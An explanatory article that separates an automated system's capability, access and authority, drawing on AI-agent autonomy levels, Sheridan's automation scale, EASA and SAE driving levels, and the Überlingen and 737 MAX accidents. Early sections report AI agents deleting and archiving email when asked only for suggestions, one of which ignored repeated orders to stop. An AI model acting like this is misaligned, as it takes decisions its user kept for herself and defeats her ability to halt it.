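# Separating what an AI can do from what it is authorized to do in autonomy frameworks

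## What is the difference between being able to act and being authorized to act?

An autonomy framework sorts machines into autonomy levels by how independently they operate, usually from fully manual to fully autonomous. Aviation, driving and military doctrine all have such frameworks. Since 2025, researchers and companies have proposed new ones for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through tools, such as a mail program or a web browser, and not only by producing text. Critics object that a single level covers at least two facts: what the machine can do, and what somebody has allowed it to do without asking first.

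An agent may be able to take an action that it isn't authorized to take. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user called Emily who asks her agent to suggest which work emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. Emily checks the mailbox at once and finds that she has lost nothing important, since the archived threads were low-priority and the deleted messages were promotions.

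The agent still did something wrong. Emily had asked for advice, and the agent made the decision she had kept for herself. Zhang and colleagues identify problems of control, trust and accountability: she can no longer assume that a request for suggestions will produce only suggestions, and at work she may have to answer for what the agent did in her name. The breach is more than a technicality, even though it had no victim. Emily learned that only by going through the mailbox, which is the chore she had handed over. The good outcome also depended on the agent's judgment of what counts as junk, which she had never agreed to rely on.

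Something very similar happened to a real user in February 2026, with a worse outcome. Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, told an agent running on the OpenClaw software to suggest what it would archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the harness (the software that gives a model tools, runs its actions and may stop it to ask for approval) had to condense the earlier conversation to make room. By Yue's account, her instruction was lost in the process, and the agent began deleting emails. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ran to her computer and halted it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

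Both agents took out-of-authorization actions, meaning actions that they were able to take but that nobody had allowed, whether or not they did harm. Zhang and colleagues define this precisely with an "authorization contract", A = (I, C, O), where I is the instruction in the user's own words, C is a set of completion criteria, and O is a set of actions outside the assignment. A run completes the task if it satisfies at least one criterion in C, and it is out of authorization if it contains at least one action in O. For Emily, C might contain "returns a list of messages to archive or delete", and O would contain archiving a thread and deleting a message. Her agent's run then counts as both complete and out of authorization, as did about a sixth of all runs in AuthorizationBench, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built on such contracts.

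### Separate facts about one inbox

Emily is the agent's principal, the person or organization that an agent acts for and gets its authority from. The other basic terms also apply to her case, and changing one part of it at a time helps show what stays the same.

Capability is what a system can do, given its skill and design, whoever is using it. Emily's agent can tell a promotion from a client's letter and can operate a mail program. With a better model inside, it would sort the mail more accurately. Her request would still be a request for suggestions, so the better agent would have no more right to delete anything than the old one had. (Computer security has a rival meaning for the word. In *AgentCap* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, a "capability" is a narrow token that a policy engine issues after it has approved an action. That is closer to a permission than to a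 skill.)

Access is what a system's tools, credentials and connections let it reach in a particular deployment. Suppose Emily's account is on Gmail. A program that connects to Gmail has to request one or more scopes, and Google lists what each one gives access to. The read-only scope lets a program view messages and settings. The "modify" scope also lets it compose and send messages, but it needs the full scope to delete messages permanently without going through the trash. Emily wanted the agent only to read and suggest, so the read-only scope would have been enough. Under that scope, the same agent with the same instruction could not have deleted any promotional emails.

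Google calls these settings "authorization scopes", which invites confusion. A user who accepts the modify scope gives the program certain kinds of access to her mail, but she hasn't yet decided which messages it should remove. The same gap between access and authority caused Yue's trouble. Her orders to stop made it clear that the agent had no authority to continue, but it kept its access until she got to the machine.

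Some writers count access as part of capability. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines a set K_g of everything that an agent g can technically do given its model, tools, credentials and execution environment, and separates that set from authority. This is enough for many purposes. In practice, though, it is more useful to have separate words for access and skill, because people change them in different ways. Emily can replace a credential in a few minutes, while the model's skill is mostly up to the company that trained it.

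Authority is the right to decide or act without asking, granted by someone entitled to grant it. Authorization is the act of granting authority, or the record of that grant. If Emily writes back "fine, delete the promotions", the agent gains the authority to delete them, although its code and credentials haven't changed. If a colleague types the same sentence, the agent gains no authority, because the colleague has no right over Emily's mail. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists authority and competencies as separate faculties of an agent, and mentions a police officer's authority to make arrests. An officer who retires is just as good at making arrests the next day, but no longer holds the powers of the office.

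Authority also depends on the setting. In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) describe capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and the place where it works. In their scheme, a grant covers one robot doing one class of task at one site, so the same robot can hold different grants in a warehouse and a care home. The paper is an untested proposal, and their company, Wybe Labs, promotes its own certification scheme for robots, but the distinction between capability and permission does not depend on the scheme.

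A permission is a specific action, or class of actions, that falls within the authority granted. Permissions usually change when the authority changes, but they can also change while it stays the same. Suppose Emily's standing rule lets the agent delete promotions more than a month old. The agent may not delete a sale notice that arrived yesterday, but it may do so in five weeks, even if Emily grants nothing new.

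Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and how easily someone can undo the effects of an action. Emily's agent both archived and deleted mail, and these actions differ a good deal in reversibility. Archiving only takes a message out of the inbox, as Brown University's *Decide Whether to Delete or Archive in Google Mail* explains. A deleted message stays in the trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. Emily can move it back during that time, but she can't recover it herself afterward. On a work account, an administrator can restore permanently deleted mail for a further 25 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. So after 30 days, whether a deletion can be undone can depend on the type of account, even when the agent and its instruction are the same.

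Accountability is the duty of an identified person or organization to answer for an outcome and bear its consequences. The law of agency has long had rules on this for human agents. If Emily's agent had thrown away a client's letter, the client would have complained to Emily or her firm. The firm could decide that its IT department answers for whatever agents do in staff mailboxes. Somebody else inside the firm would then have to explain the lost letter, but the agent, its credentials, Emily's instruction and the 30 days in the trash would stay the same.

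### Four combinations of capability and authority

Capability and authority vary separately, so a person or device can have high or low capability with either wide or narrow authority. In the table below, authority is "wide" when the holder needs no approval for most of what it is able to do, and "narrow" when it usually needs approval.

| | Wide authority | Narrow authority |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | A head chef who sets the menu and orders the food | A pharmacist who sees that a dose is wrong and must call the doctor before changing it |
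| Low capability | A circuit breaker that cuts the current | A cashier in the first week who calls a supervisor for every refund |

A pharmacist who phones a doctor for approval may know more about the drug than the doctor does, and nobody takes the call as a sign of incompetence. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework written at the oil company ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe that human organizations routinely separate ability from authorization. Someone fully able to do a task alone may still need approval first. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe the same arrangement for software, in which an agent that does well on benchmarks must still consult its user before each action.

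The circuit breaker is an unusual case. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, defines the ordinary low-voltage kind as a device that people can open and close by hand and that opens the circuit automatically at a predetermined overcurrent. This automatic response is all it does on its own, but its authority to do it is complete, and it cuts the power without anyone's approval at the time. That authority is a decision people made in advance, when they chose the threshold and installed the device, rather than a right of the kind a police officer holds.

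A circuit breaker is allowed to cut the power without human approval because a wire can overheat before anyone reaches the fuse box, and whoever gets there can switch the power back on. Inagaki and Sheridan, two researchers on human-machine systems, make a related argument that whether "the human must have final authority over the automation" depends on context, partly because humans have limited capabilities. The closest equivalent among AI agents is Feng and colleagues' example of an agent that can only call a calculator and runs in the background without supervision. The breaker and the calculator agent suggest that authority doesn't always grow with capability, since a device sometimes gets full authority because it can do so little.

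### Why people use levels, and a test for what a level measures

People reduce these many facts about a single inbox to one level for practical reasons. A level is short, and it lets people compare systems that otherwise have little in common. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, value levels because they help determine what kind of oversight an agent needs, and where and when it needs it. Zheng and colleagues wanted few levels with plain meanings because lawyers and risk officers take part in their company's reviews, and they feared that reviewers would ignore a complicated scheme or apply it inconsistently. Levels are also easy to write into rules. In Eide and Holt's proposal, a robot that physically assists people may not operate above level A2, and a human must supervise it live.

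A single autonomy score can conflate what an agent is able to do with what it is authorized to do. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. An agent can therefore rank as highly independent because it is good at its tasks, regardless of what its users have allowed it to do.

A thought experiment in two steps can detect this kind of conflation in any scheme:

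1. Hold the system fixed, including its model, tools and credentials, and change only what it may do without asking. See whether the level moves.
2. Hold the permission fixed and change only the system. See whether the level moves.

An approval prompt in the harness counts as part of permission because it enforces a limit on authority. If a scheme's level changes only in the first step, it tracks authority, and if it changes only in the second, it tracks capability. If the level changes in neither step, the scheme measures something else or is too coarse to register the change. If it changes in both and the scheme doesn't show which change moved it, the scheme mixes authority with capability.

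On an imaginary scale for mail assistants, a level 1 assistant suggests deletions and a level 2 assistant carries them out alone. Emily's assistant is at level 2 until she tells it to ask first, which drops it to level 1. She then lifts that restriction but installs a simpler program that can label messages but not delete them, so the assistant is at level 1 again. Someone who later finds "level 1" in the firm's records can't tell whether Emily restricted the assistant or the software couldn't delete messages. The difference matters to anyone who wants to raise the level, because the first case requires a new instruction and the second requires new software.

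Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by using two separate ranks, C1 to C5 for what a system can do and A1 to A5 for what it may do. One of their deployed systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They rate it C4 because it can plan and complete a whole workflow from a goal. But they run it at A3, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt downstream data. The company could also run it at A2, where it would only recommend repairs. Switching between A2 and A3, which is the first step of the test, changes only the A rank, so the company would not need to reassess the C4 rating.

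The second step would change both ranks, even though only the system is replaced. In this framework the capability rank sets a ceiling on the allowed rank, so replacing the system with a C2 adviser would force the allowed rank down from A3 to A2. The record would still show the drop from C4 to C2, so a reader could trace the cause.

A mixed scale gives an agent a single rank for what it is both able and allowed to do alone. That rank tells people what to expect only if the agent never acts without permission. Emily's agent was able to delete mail but had no permission to, so such a scale would have ranked it as only an adviser on the day it deleted part of her inbox.

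## What do the automation scales from aviation and human factors measure?

The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and comes from research on underwater robot arms. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how a person at the surface could control such an arm with different amounts of help from a computer. In the 1970s nobody could build a robot that would do varied jobs on the seabed alone, so the two MIT engineers wanted a computer that could run the arm for short periods while a person supervised.

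In the same laboratory, T. L. Brooks was building a system of this type called SUPERMAN. An operator could teach it to take a nut off a bolt by placing the arm on the nut, recording the position, and entering commands to grip, turn and pull. Strong resistance to the pull meant the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. Once the nut came free, the arm put it in a box and returned control to the operator. The operator could also take over at any moment by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

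Suppose an operator chooses a robot arm's task, the steps and when to start, and the arm then does the whole job without help. The arm decides almost nothing, so its level on an automation scale depends on whether the scale measures the work a machine does or the decisions it makes.

### What each of the ten levels specifies

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens reworded the list in 2000, and most people now quote that wording. The table paraphrases their version and shows what is new at each level.

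| Level | Arrangement | What the level specifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human decides and does everything | Work: the computer does none |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options | Work: finding options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | Work: sorting options |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | Work: recommending |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Approval: the human must say yes |
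| 6 | The computer carries it out unless the human objects within a limited time | Veto: the human has a deadline |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the human | Information: the human always gets a report |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the human only if asked | Information: on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the human only if it decides to | Information: at the computer's discretion |
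| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the human | No approval, veto or right to information |

Up to level 4, the computer does more of the analysis at each level, but the human still chooses and acts. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same work with the same freedom, and only the human's right to be told about it decreases.

Toshiyuki Inagaki's *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* ("Automated driving for what, and for whom?"; 稲垣, 2018) gives aviation examples for several levels. Inagaki puts TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, at level 4 because it recommends one maneuver and the pilot decides whether to fly it. An advanced version that flew the maneuver itself once the pilot pressed "OK" would be at level 5. His level 6 example is a system that detects a sudden loss of cabin pressure, warns the crew, starts a countdown, and descends unless the crew vetoes the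 descent in time. At level 7, he puts software that moves the rudder to keep an aircraft straight after an engine fails and reports this to the pilots afterward.

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the human doesn't respond. If a pilot had passed out from lack of oxygen, an automatic descent would not start at level 5 but would at level 6. This is a good reason to use level 6 for decompression, and it fits Inagaki and Sheridan's view that the human shouldn't have final authority in every context. Inagaki's slides divide the scale into a part where the human has the final decision and a part where the machine does, and the change from approval to veto is the natural border. They also include a "level 6.5" for machines that act and inform the human at the same moment, such as a Japanese train-protection system that brakes as soon as a train exceeds its permitted speed. The original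 scale has no level between a warning with time to object and a report after the fact.

The two-step test for conflation gives a mixed result here, because the upper levels depend mostly on authority and the lower ones on how much of the task the software does. If an airline leaves the descent software alone but requires the crew to confirm every descent, the level falls from 6 to 5, so it tracks authority. If the airline instead keeps the countdown and replaces the software, the level stays at 6 whether the new program is better or worse at choosing a safe altitude. But a program that can only list possible altitudes drops to level 2, however much freedom the airline would have given it.

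The scale doesn't measure skill. A program that picked maneuvers at random and flew them without telling anyone would be at level 10. A high level therefore doesn't show that a machine is good at its job, although the word "level" can lead people to think it does.

The 1978 wording also suggests that Sheridan and Verplank cared more about who makes the decisions than who does the work. At level 1, the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. Brooks's arm arguably belongs at this lowest level, even though it removes the nut without help. At level 10, the computer even decides whether the job should be done.

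### A separate level for each stage

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and let a designer set a different level of automation for each. TCAS ranks high on the first two stages because it tracks nearby aircraft and works out the danger automatically. It ranks in the middle on choosing an action, because it recommends a maneuver that the pilot may decline, and at the bottom on carrying it out, because the pilot flies the maneuver. Brooks's arm has nearly the opposite profile, because the operator chooses the action and the arm carries it out.

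This version shows more clearly which part of a task the machine does, but it still doesn't show why. If a pilot has to fly a maneuver by hand, the autopilot may be unable to do it or the airline may forbid it, and the level for that stage is the same either way. Some of the ten descriptions also fit the early stages poorly. For example, it is unclear what it would mean for a pilot to veto a pressure reading.

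The 2000 paper is clearer about ability when it explains how to choose a level. Designers should first consider the effects on the human operator, such as workload and loss of skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. Reliability is a property of the machine, and the paper treats it as a reason to give the machine more or less freedom, not as part of the level itself. This is a sensible way to connect ability and authority, but a reader who sees only the final level can't recover the reasoning.

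### Should designers give up levels?

Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. They continued to do so, and FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors design standard, includes an exhibit of levels "from high to low". By 2018 there was enough disagreement for the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* to publish a special issue. In it, David Kaber, who had developed a scale with Mica Endsley in 1999, discussed the criticisms, and other researchers replied.

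EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the objections that Kaber took up, including that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". This is true of the ten-level scale. Level 7, for example, requires the computer to report what it did, which doesn't establish who is responsible for a bad result.

Kaber still wanted to keep levels and make them more detailed, with descriptions of how people respond to each one. He hoped a level could predict an operator's performance, workload and situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is going on). He also argued that levels were convenient and that designers had no ready substitute.

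Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that a convenient model is of little use if it predicts badly. They reexamined a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues, which had found that levels predict human performance. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students. When Jamieson and Skraaning considered those four alongside their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, most of the correlations with the degree of automation were zero. In their own experiment, the operators' situation awareness rose with automation. This goes against what Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, calls the automation conundrum, in which operators become less likely to notice critical information and be able to take over as automation increases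 and becomes more reliable.

Five experiments are too few to prove that levels have no effect in real workplaces. A zero in this comparison means that an experiment found no statistically significant ranking, which can also happen when an experiment is small. But using levels to predict performance requires evidence from trained operators, and there was very little of it.

Jamieson and Skraaning quote an FAA working group which found that several airlines had first written policies around a simple hierarchy of automation levels, then concluded from using them that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight-management computer separately and in different combinations. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination for the situation. A pilot who steers by hand with automatic thrust isn't clearly at a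 higher or lower level than one who uses the autopilot and sets thrust by hand, so neither could tell from a rule that permits "level 3" what they are allowed to do.

According to Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Endsley defended levels as useful but held that designers need a model covering more factors, and in her own model the level is one variable among several. Sheridan, who started the idea of levels, wrote that they were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation", a phrase Canellas and Haga (2020) quote in *Unsafe At Any Level* to criticize the levels for cars. He also doubted that designers could ever make a science out of dividing work between people and machines.

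Another contributor, Neelam Naikar, objected that levels describe "who does what" when designers need to know "who can do what", as Kaber summarizes it. She argued that people and machines can often do the same tasks, and that a good design lets them swap as conditions change. But an organization also has to settle who *may* do what. Even if two crew members can both land an aircraft, it matters which of them is allowed to take the controls from the other.

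The exchange supports a narrower use of the scale than many people made of it. The scale can describe how a human and a computer share one decision at one moment. The evidence that it predicts human performance outside the laboratory is weak, and it never recorded what someone had authorized.

### Researchers who already separated the terms

Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues had drawn the distinction by 2004, in work on software agents and robots that share tasks with people. They wrote that "autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, or self-directedness, the freedom to govern oneself. They described an agent by several sets of actions: those it is capable of, those its circumstances make possible, those it is permitted to take, and those it is obliged to take.

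People can change a robot's capabilities, opportunities and permissions separately. A stronger arm adds capabilities, an unlocked door makes more actions possible, and a new policy changes permissions. These sets overlap only partly. A robot may have permission to lift a crate that is too heavy for it, or be able to open a cabinet without having permission to do so. Out-of-authorization actions are those that an agent has the ability and opportunity, but not the permission, to take. A single scale can't capture these differences, since one agent may have more permissions while another has more skill.

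In 2012, Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed four terms for machines that share control with a person: ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ability is having the skill and resources to do something, including enough time. Authority is what someone is allowed to do. Control is actually influencing what happens, and responsibility is a duty assigned beforehand and judged afterward. In their scheme, a level of automation is only the machine's share of control.

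They also distinguished two kinds of authority. A driver and a car may each have some authority to steer, and they may separately have authority to change how steering authority is divided between them. In HAVEit, a European project that built prototypes of highly automated cars, the driver could normally switch between three modes, while the car could only propose a switch. If a sensor degraded, the most automated mode became unavailable because the car could no longer support it. If a crash was too close for the driver to react, the car could take full control by itself.

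Flemisch and colleagues drew ability and authority as separate bars on one diagram, so a reader can see which one has changed. A failed sensor shortens the car's ability bar, while a new rule about who may switch modes changes only the authority markings. The ten-level scale does not show this difference. Flemisch and colleagues also wanted no one to hold more authority than their ability supports, or more responsibility than their authority supports. They knowingly broke that rule in the emergency case, where the driver could override the car even without the ability to handle the situation, because the law at the time required that drivers could always override such interventions.

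### Überlingen and the 737 MAX

On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying toward each other at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, instructed the same crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

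The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed their TCAS instructions. The German accident investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as one of the most important protections against a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS maneuver instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such a maneuver, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

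The new rule didn't change the TCAS software, which engineers improved later in a separate step. It also didn't change the level that Inagaki gives TCAS, since the system still recommends one maneuver and the pilot still flies it. The ten-level scale covers one human and one computer, but the crew at Überlingen received opposite instructions from another human and a computer. Even between the pilot and TCAS, Level 4 doesn't capture the present rule, because it leaves the human free to decline the advice, while the rule requires a safety reason for doing so.

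Boeing added a program called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make it handle like earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed it down by moving the adjustable horizontal stabilizer on the tail. In the early design, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed a second signal indicating sharp maneuvering, and could move the stabilizer by at most about 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the need for the second signal, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. The finished version relied on one sensor at a time and could activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

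Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Flight-control engineers use the word "authority" for how far a system can move a control surface. MCAS's authority had roughly quadrupled, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. In the terms that apply to Emily's inbox, its access had grown, but it was no better at distinguishing a nose that was really too high from a faulty sensor reading. Its place on the ten-level scale also stayed the same, because it still acted without the approval of the pilots, whose manuals didn't explain it.

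Only someone who knew the extent of what MCAS could do should have authorized it to act without pilot approval. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the conditions in which MCAS could operate. Relying on a description of a more limited system, that group had removed MCAS from its report on the aircraft, so airline manuals and training left it out as well. When the FAA let the aircraft fly again in 2020, it required software that compares two sensors, activates only once for each high-nose event, and never moves the stabilizer so far that pilots can't counter it with the control column.

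### How EASA classifies AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a newer scheme for AI in aviation that explicitly names the human's authority. Its March 2024 guidance sorts applications into six levels, based on what the AI system does and how much authority the "end user", such as a pilot or controller, has. EASA defines authority as the power to make decisions without approval from anyone else in the operation.

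| EASA level | What the AI system does | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyze information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the human decide | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the human's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the human's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, with safeguards | Limited, when the system raises an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Not applicable |

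The descriptions of the system's work follow the four stages from 2000 fairly closely, and the main addition is the authority column. From 1A to 2A, the system takes over more of the task while the human keeps full authority, so the table shows directly that automation can increase without reducing human authority. The ten-level scale implies the same at its lower levels, where the computer does more of the analysis and the human still chooses, but readers have to infer the human's authority from each description.

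EASA still ties the two columns together. Each level pairs one description of the work with one degree of authority, so an operator who wanted to record full user authority for a 2B system without changing its work would have to reclassify it as 2A. The authority column also covers only the end user. It would show that a pilot has full authority over an AI adviser, but not whether the pilot or the controller prevails when the two disagree, the question the Tupolev's crew faced over Überlingen.

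## What do the SAE driving levels classify, and who authorizes the car?

EASA's levels for aviation AI specify how much authority the human keeps, but the best-known levels for cars do not. The car levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called by its document number, J3016. SAE, an association of engineers, published the first edition in 2014 and prepared the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

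SAE builds the levels from three concepts. One is the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, braking, signaling, watching the road and responding to what happens there. It excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel. A car at SAE's top level still goes where somebody sends it, while at the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale the computer also decides whether to do the job.

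*Fallback* is the response when a feature fails or is about to leave the conditions it can handle. A person or the system must then keep driving or bring the car to a stable stop, for instance on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the maker designed the feature for, such as slow freeway traffic in fair weather.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
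|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

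At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but has to take over when the system signals them to. At Level 4, that person may fall asleep, because the car can reach a safe stop by itself.

Each SAE level describes a driving feature, so one car can have features at several levels, such as Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 feature for valet parking. SAE calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers label categories without ranking them. A higher level therefore doesn't mean better driving. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather needs much more advanced technology.

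### The manufacturer decides the level

According to SAE International, levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and reflect the manufacturer's "design intent". The manufacturer assigns a level based on what it knows about the feature's design, because nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would establish the level. Users can learn from the level which part of the driving they should expect to do themselves.

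A feature keeps its level even when the car or the human falls short. If the user of a Level 3 feature falls asleep, that user is still supposed to take over. A feature designed for Level 5 doesn't automatically drop to Level 4 when it encounters a road it can't handle. J3016 also "imposes no requirements", so an engineer can use it to argue that a feature isn't Level 4, but not that the feature is therefore unsafe.

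The SAE levels, defined in J3016, record how the maker plans to divide the driving between the car and the human. They don't measure skill or legal permission, and SAE doesn't claim that they do. The two-step test for conflation shows this. The first step changes only the car's permission. In SAE's example, a car that can drive on every road in the United States can still be at Level 5 even if legal restrictions keep it out of Canada and Mexico. The second step makes the software better or worse while the permission stays the same. The level changes only if the maker also changes how the car and the human divide the driving.

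### One car in three situations

Suppose a company designs a car to drive around one city without supervision. It first tests the car on public streets with a trained safety driver, who watches the road and can take over. The car is at Level 4 even during these tests, though some critics would put it at Level 3 at most because its safety depends on a human. SAE International rejects a similar argument, saying that a feature designed for Level 4 doesn't become Level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it.

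The company then removes the safety driver. The car is still at Level 4, but somebody has decided that it may now drive with nobody on board ready to brake. That decision matters a lot to other people on the street, and they can't learn about it from the level.

Finally, the company installs the same hardware and software in a car for consumers and tells buyers to watch the road at all times. The feature is now at Level 2, even if it drives exactly as it did before. J3016 supports this classification because it bases the user's role on both the system's design and the instructions the user receives. In effect, the level is lower because the maker has not authorized the system to drive unsupervised.

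In another passage of J3016, SAE notes that a Level 2 feature is capable of only limited detection and response, so there are events it can't recognize. A car that could safely drive around the city with no one inside doesn't match that description. The level thus depends on intent in one passage and on ability in another, and SAE doesn't settle which prevails when they conflict.

### How much of the confusion is SAE's fault?

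SAE has been less careful in its publicity than in its standard. SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019) introduced a chart for consumers, called J3016 the industry's most-cited reference for automated-vehicle "capabilities", and described Level 5 as "full vehicle autonomy". The newsletter SAE Update (2021) again presented J3016 as a reference for capabilities.

J3016 avoids the word "autonomous", although SAE's publicists used it. One reason SAE gives for avoiding the word is that robotics researchers have long used it for systems with the "ability and authority to make decisions independently".

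The level numbers also cause confusion, because most people who see six numbers running from "no automation" to "full automation" will assume that 4 is better than 3. SAE says the numbers aren't ranks, but it also says that it built on an earlier German scheme and added distinctions for a "step-wise progression through the levels".

Manufacturers have added to the confusion. Some advertise "Level 2+", although SAE rules out such labels. Tesla sold a feature called Full Self-Driving that the driver has to supervise. It has now renamed the feature "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe (Salisbury, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*). The new name better describes the driver's role, which has not changed.

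Regulators have a better reason to rely on the levels, since SAE lists answering "questions of scope" for laws and regulations among J3016's purposes. A legislature can reasonably use a level to define which cars a law covers, but not as evidence that a car is safe.

The text of J3016 mostly does not conflate skill with legal permission. SAE is partly to blame for people reading it that way, because it chose the level numbers and wrote the publicity.

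### The work left to the driver

Other critics object to what the levels expect of people. Canellas and Haga begin with Walter Huang, who died in March 2018 when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla argued that the crash could only have happened because Huang wasn't paying attention. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Autopilot had steered the car toward the barrier and that Huang had probably been distracted by a game on his phone.

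Canellas and Haga call Level 2 a textbook case of "leftover allocation", in which designers automate whatever the technology permits and assume the human will do the rest. The driver is left to watch the road and the automation continuously, notice when something is going wrong, and take over at once. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people can't keep up this kind of monitoring for long. The driver also has to judge when using the feature is appropriate, often without knowing what the software can and can't detect.

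Canellas and Haga's argument concerns the human's ability, which J3016 takes for granted, just as it accepts the manufacturer's account of the machine's ability. The levels can give a driver a duty that few people are able to perform, and nothing in the classification would reveal the problem. SAE could correctly reply that J3016 only describes who is supposed to do what, but that would concede that the levels don't assess whether the driver can do it.

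Level 3 has a related weakness, and *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2018) examines ways to improve the level's definition. A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it asks the user, who may have been reading or watching a film, to take over. J3016 allows a backup that stops the car in its lane if the user doesn't respond, but it doesn't require one and treats it as outside the levels.

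Designers have to decide what happens when the human doesn't respond, as with the unconscious pilot in Inagaki's decompression example. The problem is more serious here because the system asks the human to take over just when it can no longer handle the situation.

### Classifying cars by who is responsible

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, thinks no government should write the SAE levels into its safety rules. One of his reasons is that J3016 doesn't require a Level 2 feature to switch off outside the conditions it was made for, so a driver may be able to use a divided-highway feature on a road with cross traffic.

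Koopman (2024), in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, argues that drivers pay less attention as the automation improves, so a car that drives almost perfectly is especially hard to supervise. He proposes defining "Level 2+" as a Level 2 feature that can also turn at intersections or take highway ramps, and regulating it like Level 3. Manufacturers could then no longer avoid the stricter rules by labeling an almost self-driving car as driver assistance.

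He has also proposed a replacement for the levels. Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User’s Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, starts from the responsibilities of the person in the car. Warg, Thorsén and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles*, summarize his four modes:

- **Driver assistance:** a licensed driver drives, with help from safety and convenience features.
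- **Supervised automation:** the car keeps its lane and speed, while a licensed driver monitors the road and handles everything else.
- **Autonomous operation:** there is no human driver, and the vehicle is responsible for driving and safety.
- **Vehicle testing:** a trained safety driver guards against dangerous behavior, which everyone should expect from a feature under test.

The modes include rules about who is liable for crashes. In supervised automation, the driver is responsible, but the manufacturer has to provide monitoring that keeps the driver alert, according to autoevolution's *AV safety expert proposes a new classification for autonomy levels*. In testing, the company is liable unless the safety driver clearly did something wrong.

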